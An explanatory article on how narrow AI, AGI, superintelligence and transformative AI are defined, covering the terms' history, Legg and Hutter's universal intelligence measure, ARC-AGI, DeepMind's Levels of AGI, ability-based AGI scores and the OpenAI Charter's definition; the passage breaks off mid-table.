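# Narrow AI, AGI and transformative AI: how they are defined, and whether AGI is necessary

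## What the terms mean and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, reading an X-ray or planning a week's work. Researchers often classify these machines by the range of tasks they can do. Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly human-level ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI of any design that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. "Advanced AI" refers to the most capable present or future systems, with no fixed threshold.

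Several companies name AGI as their goal. Researchers disagree about whether the idea is coherent, whether some existing system already qualifies, and whether the large changes that people expect from AI depend on it. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount is about words, because two people may use "AGI" to mean quite different machines.

### Where the words came from

The founders of the field aimed at general ability before anyone had a term for it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop from which the term *artificial intelligence* dates. In it, John McCarthy and his co-proposers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would, in "a visible future",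 handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does.

The philosopher Searle (1980) later distinguished "weak AI" from "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Weak AI was the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Neither term referred to the range of tasks a system can do. Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese symbols and English rules for matching one batch to another. The man follows the rules so well that his written answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese.

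Searle's main example was a very narrow program from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man in a restaurant ate his burnt hamburger. Even so, it would have confirmed strong AI in Searle's sense if it had truly understood the stories, whereas a machine that did every job without understanding any of them would not have.

Other writers then borrowed the vocabulary to describe breadth. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for something close to what people now call AGI, and he paired it with "narrow AI" rather than "weak AI". It is unclear when he started doing this. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) credits him with introducing "narrow AI" in 2005. The AI researcher Goertzel (2007) also believed he had picked up the term from Kurzweil, but Goertzel's later recollections seem to date Kurzweil's usage to about 2002.

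Accounts also differ on who coined "artificial general intelligence". The earliest known use is in Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and thinking machines would destabilise relations between great powers. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. He added that such systems need not be conscious, which separates his term from Searle's. He also doubted that they would closely resemble people, and thought AI would probably develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

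Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel found that title too provocative, since narrow AI is also real, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought the phrase lacked pizazz but received no better suggestion. "Strong AI" was already in use, but Goertzel explained in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he rejected it because Searle had given it another meaning and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of a program like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later, when someone pointed it out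 to him.

Goertzel remembers the book as a 2005 publication, but its publisher, Springer, lists the hardcover of Goertzel and Pennachin (2006), *Artificial General Intelligence*, under 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007. The editors write in it that they "christen" a previously unnamed body of work. A journalist who dates the term to 1997, 2002 or 2007 may be referring, respectively, to its first use, its independent reinvention or the public naming of a research field.

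Researchers in that field organised under the name. Goertzel helped to organise a first workshop in 2006 and a full conference in 2008, and he found that many researchers had been working towards general intelligence quietly, for fear of what colleagues would think. They defined their work in contrast to mainstream AI. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* described most AI of the day as narrow, meaning that programs showed intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or algebra. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a volume on AGI, Wang and Goertzel included the ability to generalise broadly to fundamentally new areas in their description of general intelligence. A machine with a long but fixed list of skills would not meet this requirement, because it could not learn new ones.

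Many more terms have come into use since then. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. It groups the terms by what they describe: the form of the system, the technical path to it, its effect on society, or a specific dangerous capability. "Transformative AI" belongs with the terms about effects. "Frontier AI", the focus of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, usually refers to the most capable models at the time, so the models it covers change with every major release. "General-purpose AI", a category in the European Union's AI Act, covers systems with many uses, whether or not they reach human level. Even so, writers often use several of these newer terms interchangeably.

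### What language models did to the old contrast

In 2007, "narrow" fairly described nearly all AI that worked, because engineers built one program for each job. Language models, which are programs that predict text, changed that. Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and train it on an enormous quantity of writing, a stage called pretraining. At each point the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The writing includes contracts, computer code, recipes and mathematical proofs, so a network that predicts it well has to gain some competence in all of them. Developers then train the model further, rewarding helpful answers and correct solutions to problems that a computer can check.

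A model by itself only turns an input into an output. For longer tasks, engineers wrap it in a harness, software that feeds it the task, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the harness shows the model the code, the model replies with an instruction to run a test, and the harness runs the test and passes back the result. This repeats until the repair works or the budget runs out. A system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal in this way is called an agent. Researchers compare models and agents on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score on an agent benchmark reflects both the model and the harness, so a better harness can raise it with no change to the model.

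One such model can do thousands of tasks, most of which nobody trained it for separately, so it does not fit Pennachin and Goertzel's description of narrow AI. Whether it fits their idea of general intelligence is harder to judge, because its failures are uneven. It may write a working program in an unfamiliar style and then overlook a plain instruction in the same request. Goertzel liked the word "general" partly because it echoes the "g factor", the psychologists' name for whatever IQ tests are supposed to measure. Psychologists posit this factor because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Employers make a similar inference when they treat a good degree as a sign of competence at work that no examiner tested. For a language model, somebody has to check whether doing well on some tasks predicts doing well on others.

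"Narrow" has also become ambiguous, because a system can be configured for one domain while the model underneath can do much more. A bank's customer-service assistant may answer only questions about accounts, even though its model could also draft a will. Some descriptions of the difference between narrow AI and AGI are outdated. *Embodied Intelligence* contrasts narrow AI, which runs through a fixed programming framework, with AGI, which learns for itself by interacting with its environment. But AlphaZero, the Google program that reached superhuman strength at go, chess and shogi, learned by playing against itself, and it is narrow by any ordinary standard.

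### Four properties that the labels mix

Distinguishing four things clears up much of the confusion. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Skill is how well it does them. Autonomy is how far it pursues a goal without human direction at each step. Effect is what changes in the world because people use the system.

The common labels combine these inconsistently. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) divides AI into narrow, general and superintelligent by task scope and performance (generality and skill), but its description of superintelligent AI also requires autonomous self-improvement. Under one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a strong AI is "entirely autonomous", beyond any influence from human operators. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about future war, treats superintelligence, AGI and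 strong AI as the same thing. Gubrud's 1997 definition already combined a comparison with the brain, a claim about general knowledge and a test of practical use.

Four systems show how far an AI can have some of these properties without the others. The first two are a chess engine and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The third is a frontier language model of 2026. The fourth is a network of agents inside a firm. At an insurer, for example, one agent might read claims, another check them against the policy, another look for fraud, and a coordinating agent pass work between them.

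| System | Generality | Skill | Autonomy | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Far above any human player | Chooses every move, in a game that a person sets up | Large in chess, slight elsewhere |
| AlphaFold | One family of problems in molecular biology | Often close to laboratory measurement | Almost none: a scientist supplies a sequence and gets back a structure | Large in structural biology |
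| Frontier language model, 2026 | Very wide | Expert on some tasks, poor on others | Low in a chat window, much higher in an agent's harness | Wide use, with the economic size in dispute |
| Insurer's network of agents | Small for each agent, larger for the whole | Limited by the weakest agent and by errors in passing work along | High if claims go through without a person's approval | Confined to one firm, unless others copy it |

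The chess engine has superhuman skill, and some writers are willing to call it a restricted sort of superintelligence. *AI as IA* (2025) takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of a "domain-specific" superintelligence and gives Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples. It describes Deep Blue as the narrower of the two, so even narrow systems differ in breadth. AlphaFold has changed how a science works with very little breadth and almost no autonomy. The language model's autonomy depends largely on the harness and on the permissions people give it, so it can't be judged without knowing the set-up. No single agent at the insurer can settle a claim, but the network can, so an assessment depends on whether one counts each agent or the whole network. Some researchers think that general capability could arise in the same way on a far larger scale, a possibility known as patchwork AGI.

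Engineers can test a system's generality, skill and autonomy before anybody buys it, but its effect depends on price, law, habit and what competitors do. The same system could reshape one industry and go unused in another. If a type of AI is defined by its effects, people can apply the label with confidence only after those effects have begun to show.

### Three questions inside "is AGI necessary?"

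People who ask whether AGI is necessary may be asking what order events will happen in, what form general capability will take, or what people should build.

The evidence on whether transformative effects could come before AGI is mostly economic. It covers how much of an industry's work machines take over, what happens to output and wages, and whether the tasks that machines still cannot do hold back everything else. If software handles nine steps of a ten-step process and a person must do the tenth, the person's speed may still limit the whole process. High benchmark scores do not settle the question, because benchmarks measure skill on selected tasks and leave out the tenth step. The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. If it means a machine that matches the best human experts at everything, it is easy to believe that transformative effects would come first. On a lenient definition,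 AGI itself would arrive sooner, so there may be little chance of that.

Whether general capability would arrive in one system or in many is an engineering question. Researchers can compare a broad model with specialised systems at equal cost. They can also test whether a network of agents completes work that none of its members can complete alone, and how many errors are introduced as the agents pass the work along. Counting systems is awkward because twenty agents with different instructions may all run on copies of one model. Whether they count as one system or twenty depends on the purpose of the count. A regulator deciding where to test for dangerous abilities might look at the model, while one investigating a bad decision would have to look at the network.

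Whether AGI is needed to get the benefits of AI depends on the benefit. AlphaFold is direct evidence that a specialised system can be enough for predicting protein structures. It is much weaker evidence about running a hospital, where the work changes from hour to hour and crosses many fields. For each benefit, it is useful to compare the narrower route with the general one on cost, delay and danger. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about which route is better, because they differ in how long they would wait for a cure to avoid a given risk.

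Answering one of these questions does not commit anyone to an answer to the others. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which he wrote as a warning, is an early example of a mixed position. He saw that computers already replaced brains in many lines of work, but he called "a general replacement for the human brain" the ingredient still missing from the old predictions of mass unemployment and robot soldiers. He also expected people to copy such machines in large numbers and network them into "armies" to work on large problems, so he combined the idea of a general system with that of a network of many systems.

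## Defining AGI by abilities and learning

Generality and skill are properties of a system, so researchers can try to measure them before anyone puts it to work. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes task-oriented tests from ability-oriented tests. A task-oriented test checks how well a machine does the job it was built for, such as translating or driving. An ability-oriented test checks how well it can solve, or learn to solve, problems nobody prepared it for. A definition of AGI needs ability-oriented tests and a rule for combining their scores into one. Hernández-Orallo gives three candidates: the average (with any choice of weights), the worst score and the best score. These rules can rank the same two machines in opposite orders, and the leading definitions of general intelligence disagree partly because they combine scores differently.

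### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later worked out a mathematical definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

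To make this precise, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns sending signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person at a keyboard. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this format. Because the rewards are part of the environment, specifying the environment also specifies the goal.

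The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

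Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because there is no general way to compute K, the length of the shortest program for an environment. Finding that program would require running every shorter candidate to see what it produces. Some candidates never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of these in advance. A search can therefore lower its estimate of K as it finds shorter programs, but in general it cannot establish that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable".

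Legg and Hutter did not think this invalidated the definition. They compared defining intelligence to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. Legg and Hutter preferred to define the ideal and accept that any test only approximates it. They suggested a test that generates random programs, treats each as an environment, and weights the agent's scores by program length. The same worry applies to every benchmark for AGI, since a developer can build a machine specifically to pass it.

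Suppose only two environments exist, with complexities 2 and 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so performance in the simpler environment counts eight times as much.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Universal intelligence | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.8 |

The specialist scores higher on universal intelligence, even though it scores 0 in one of the two environments. The generalist comes out ahead on a plain average, and also on worst scores, where it has 0.8 and the specialist has 0. To overtake the specialist under Legg and Hutter's weights, the generalist would have to score above 8/9, or about 0.89, in both environments. If the gap in complexity were ten bits instead of three, it would need more than 0.999 in both. With the three-bit gap, a specialist skilled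 only in the complex environment would score only about 0.03.

The toy case exaggerates the danger, though, because it has only two environments. The full set contains many simple environments, and a machine that masters one of them and fails in the rest gets a low total score. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which collects a high reward at chess. Chess carries little weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They therefore rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, which is the right result for a measure of generality.

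It also gives some odd results. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 or below, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The rules of chess would probably take thousands of bits to write down on an ordinary computer, so the jobs people care about, which are more complicated than chess, hardly affect the score. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether a human would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

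The measure cannot weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. (Unequal weights also mean that the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which some critics of AGI cite, do not apply to the definition.) Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 is not considered correct in an IQ test. An agent that expects simple patterns is doing what people call intelligent, so the measure should reward it for that on average.

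In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) like the idea of tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but they reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they doubt that people agree on what "simple" means. Hernández-Orallo had offered a partial defence of the weighting, arguing that if physical laws and living creatures generate the problems that agents face, patternless problems should be rarer than patterned ones. That seems right, and it supports giving less weight to pure noise, but it falls far short of showing that each extra bit of complexity should halve an environment's weight.

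A more damaging result, from Hutter himself, concerns the choice of programming language, or formally of "reference machine", which affects the length of the shortest program. Switching languages changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. But a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the toy case, a language that swapped the two complexities would cut the specialist's score from 0.25 to 0.03 and leave the generalist's unchanged.

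Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how completely the score can depend on the choice of language. For any policy that a computer can follow, however stupid, they construct a language that puts most of the weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Measured in that language, the stupid policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An unfavourable language constructed in the same way can push the score of AIXI arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score on the original measure but which no computer could run. Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among the measure's virtues, but eight years later Leike and Hutter called the score "entirely subjective".

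Decision theorists, as Dominitz and Manski explain, begin by discarding dominated options, meaning those that some alternative matches in every situation and beats in at least one. This step needs no weights, but it cannot rank the agents in the toy case because neither dominates the other. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that no policy dominates any other once every computable environment counts, so any ranking depends on the weights. In practice nobody would choose the perverse languages in these proofs, and Legg and Hutter found that their ranking of simple agents stayed the same when they switched between natural ones. But somebody still has to decide which languages are natural, and Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of a mathematical answer.

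### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system nearly unlimited practice. What he wanted to measure was how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Stripped of its technical apparatus, his formula is an average over tasks of

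$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it learned from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from anything it has practised. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand. Legg and Hutter's measure distinguishes them only by the rewards the slow learner lost while learning. Chollet wants to measure the difference in how much practice they needed.

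The two definitions differ most on a machine that has memorised every answer. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table would be highly intelligent if it performed well across enough environments, and say they do not care how it works inside. They reply similarly to Searle's Chinese room, saying that understanding does not concern them if it makes no measurable difference to performance. On Chollet's formula, the look-up table scores close to zero, because all of its skill comes from priors and it never has to generalise.

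Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, because he defined its terms with the same kind of program-length mathematics. He therefore built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (later renamed ARC-AGI), that tries to hold priors and experience roughly constant, so that differences in score reflect the ability to learn. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a rule is applied. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to slide an object until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles assume only what young children know, such as that objects hold together, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry. Since the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle and the final test puzzles are secret, memorising the public ones should help very little.

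This controls experience only loosely. A developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The model's score on new test puzzles will then rise because it has practised that style of puzzle, without any gain in the efficiency Chollet wanted to measure. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grid format but made the rules harder to find, often by combining several in one puzzle.

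ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, then get through levels that build on what it has learned. The score takes account of how many actions the player used, compared with people playing the same game. This is much closer to Legg and Hutter's model, in which an agent and an environment take turns. They had complained that ordinary intelligence tests are static, because they test what somebody knows and can work out, but not how the person learns. ARC-AGI-3 requires learning during the test, and because its score depends on the number of actions used, it directly reflects at least the experience gained during the game.

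The score still leaves out the years of training before the game. It also depends on the model's harness. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The main limitation, however, is the range of tasks. Chollet's definition measures efficiency relative to a chosen scope, and a small grid world is a narrow one. The puzzles are easy for people, so a system that cannot do them lacks something people have. Success is harder to interpret, because a machine could learn such games quickly and still be slow to learn the customs of a new workplace. Chollet has said that passing ARC-AGI would not amount to AGI.

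### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, tried to cover a broad range of tasks and replaced the idea of a single threshold for AGI with a grid. The rows rank systems by performance, measured mostly in percentiles of human adults, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples come from the 2023 paper.

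| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1970s program that moved blocks on command | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
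| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. A system that writes English is compared with adults who are fluent in English, so "Competent" is a harder standard than it sounds. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Autonomy has a separate scale. To place a system, one would compare it with skilled adults on many tasks and find the level it reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programs but Emerging at most other tasks, and so Emerging overall. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI.

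Morris and colleagues combine scores by requiring a system to reach a given level on "most" tasks, which allows large gaps. Read literally, this rule would rate a system as Expert if it reached the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten and could not do the other four at all. The rule also requires a list of tasks, which they left to future work. Two laboratories using different lists could rate the same model a level or two apart without either making a mistake.

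Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel raised a different objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They argue that generality is a matter of degree, but the grid has only two levels of generality, compared with six of performance (including one for no AI). Deep Blue plays one game and AlphaZero plays three, but both are classed as narrow. A system that could do everything in an accounts department and nothing elsewhere would also have to be classed as either narrow or general, and neither seems right.

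The objection is fair, and meeting it is not simple, because a finer scale of generality needs some way of counting tasks. It is unclear, for example, whether answering letters and answering emails are one task or two. Legg and Hutter's formula provides a way to count, since it treats environments as programs and weights them by length, but the result depends on the choice of programming language.

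### Testing a machine like a person

Psychologists have faced the problem of choosing tasks for over a century. When many people take many tests, their scores on some of the tests are correlated. A statistical method called factor analysis groups these tests into broader abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is the standard classification of these abilities, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

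Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used that map to build a score for machines. They define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They select ten broad abilities, give each one 10 points, and divide the points among narrower skills. There is no fixed set of questions. The framework describes tasks with examples, and anyone can try them on a model and award the points, so different graders may reach somewhat different totals. A system with 100 points would be an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

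| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
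| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information over time | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

On retrieval, both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 lost reasoning points only on induction, where it got 2 out of 4, and on adaptation, where a test-taker must work out an unstated card-sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The storage questions are about earlier days, such as how yesterday's draft of a novel ended or what was on the shopping list, and neither model could retain this information.

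In this scheme, adaptation is worth one point out of 100, induction four and long-term storage ten. These 15 points cover the abilities closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and concede that other weights would be reasonable. Someone who thinks learning matters most would rate GPT-5 well below 57.

A more basic doubt is whether human tests suit machines. Legg and Hutter raised it in 2007 against a similar earlier proposal. An IQ test works on people partly because it relies on ways in which people are alike. A computer might instead be assembled from separate programs for shape patterns, number series and word analogies, and it could score respectably on the test but be useless at anything else. Inferring untested abilities from tested ones is also riskier with a machine. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics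 and none in long-term storage, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that many abilities of AI systems rise with the amount of computing used in pretraining. But that pattern holds across models, and each model could still have large gaps in its abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that engineering can hide gaps in a model's abilities. A developer can make up for missing long-term memory by feeding the model a huge amount of text each time, or for unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. Whether the warning is fair depends on what one is assessing. People also keep notebooks and look things up, and we don't consider them less capable for it, but they have a memory that works without these aids. Hendrycks and colleagues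 argue that the workarounds become slow and expensive, and eventually fail, on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

### What an average hides

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten abilities and objects to adding them up. A sum lets a high score in one ability make up for a total failure in another. If general intelligence needs all ten, a system that entirely lacks one of them should not be more than halfway there. Fourati's alternative is based on the family of generalised means:

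$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here the s are the scores and n is their number. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down harder, and at the extreme it equals the worst score. At p = 0, which requires a separate definition, it becomes the geometric mean, found by multiplying the n scores together and taking the nth root. For GPT-5 the product is

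$$9 \times 10 \times 10 \times 7 \times 4 \times 0 \times 4 \times 4 \times 6 \times 3 = 0$$

and the tenth root of zero is zero. The other nine scores make no difference, so on this measure GPT-5 is level with GPT-4, which has four zeros, and with a pocket calculator.

To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. He then reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, against an ordinary average of 58% (one point above the figure in the table). The 16% depends heavily on the choice of this floor. It comes from writing the scores as fractions of 1, so that the floor is a millionth of full marks. Fourati's formula puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of 10⁻⁶ gives about 10%. With the same GPT-5 scores, a floor of one percentage point would give about 39%.

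His preferred measure, which averages over all values of p from −1 to 1, gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. In support, he notes that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because his measure and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things on different scales, so there is no reason their percentages should match.

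The argument against letting high scores compensate for low ones is stronger than the particular numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and that the total could mislead. But a well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth could score close to zero on auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence close to zero, which is absurd. So some abilities must be less essential than others, and neither the average nor the geometric mean can identify them.

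The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities, because with enough subdivision almost any system or person will score zero on something. GPT-5 scores 7 out of 10 for reasoning, but zero on one of the five skills within it. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to those five skills, with the same floor for zeros, the reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% if he keeps the weights and to 5% if he drops them.

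Researchers can test whether a missing ability holds back the rest. Fourati considers a speculative successor to GPT-5 that matches it in everything except long-term storage, where it scores 3 points instead of none. The average rises from 57 to 60, and the geometric mean from 0 to 54. Fourati treats this large gain in the geometric mean as a merit of his approach, which is right if storage is a bottleneck. Forgetting the work by the next day may hardly matter for a program that takes an afternoon to write, but it matters a great deal for a job that somebody learns over months. An experimenter could give the same model better memory, change nothing else, and see which tasks it then completes.

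Fourati also applied his measure to 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model, which scored 67%. This does not mean that models went from 24% to 67% of AGI within a few months, because the benchmarks cover science questions, mathematics, programming, images and long documents, and none tests whether a model remembers what happened a week earlier. Fourati says that a percentage means little unless the tests cover every essential ability. The score of 57 for GPT-5 is also out of date, since newer models have replaced that model at the frontier.

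Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also divides general intelligence into separate abilities and compares machines with people on each. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend publishing a system's score on each ability alongside its total. The separate scores are more useful than the total to anyone with a particular job in mind. A firm that wants a model to run a six-month project, for example, can look at the zero for memory and ignore the score for musical rhythm. The scores do not settle whether the system is an AGI, because someone still has to decide which zeros are disqualifying.

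## Defining AI by the work it does and the change it causes

Scoring a system's abilities separately doesn't settle which of its gaps matter. To an employer, a gap matters if it stops the work from getting done. Herbert Simon thought along these lines in 1965, when he anticipated machines that could take over any human function in an organisation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that he discussed such machines in purely economic terms. Some later definitions of AGI also depend on which jobs a machine can do. Definitions of transformative AI are based on the resulting changes to society.

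### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which describes ability rather than work. The Charter's definition matters because OpenAI also promises in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has also contained terms that depend on AGI. But nearly every phrase in the Charter's definition has more than one reasonable reading.

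The phrase "highly autonomous" excludes tools that people must operate. A combine harvester outperforms people with scythes, but somebody has to drive it. The Charter gives no scale for autonomy, and jobs differ in how much they need. A translator may get a new text every hour, while a scientist may spend months on one problem. The phrase could sensibly be read as requiring as much independence as a competent employee has in the same job.

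OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems" and does not require any one of them to do most of the work. A thousand specialised systems, each better than people at one job, might together meet the definition, although many people would hesitate to call the collection AGI.

The Charter doesn't specify which humans an AI must "outperform", or at what cost. Beating the average bookkeeper is much easier than beating the best one. A machine might also keep better accounts than anyone alive but cost a hundred times as much as a bookkeeper, and then hardly any firm would use it.

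The hardest phrase to interpret is "most economically valuable work", because work can be counted in several ways. Suppose an economy consists of 100 one-hour tasks, and an AI outperforms people only at the routine office tasks.

| Kind of work | Number of tasks | Hourly wage | Total wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine office work | 60 | $20 | $1,200 | Yes |
| Physical work | 20 | $40 | $800 | No |
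| Expert and managerial work | 20 | $50 | $1,000 | No |
| **All work** | **100** | | **$3,000** | |

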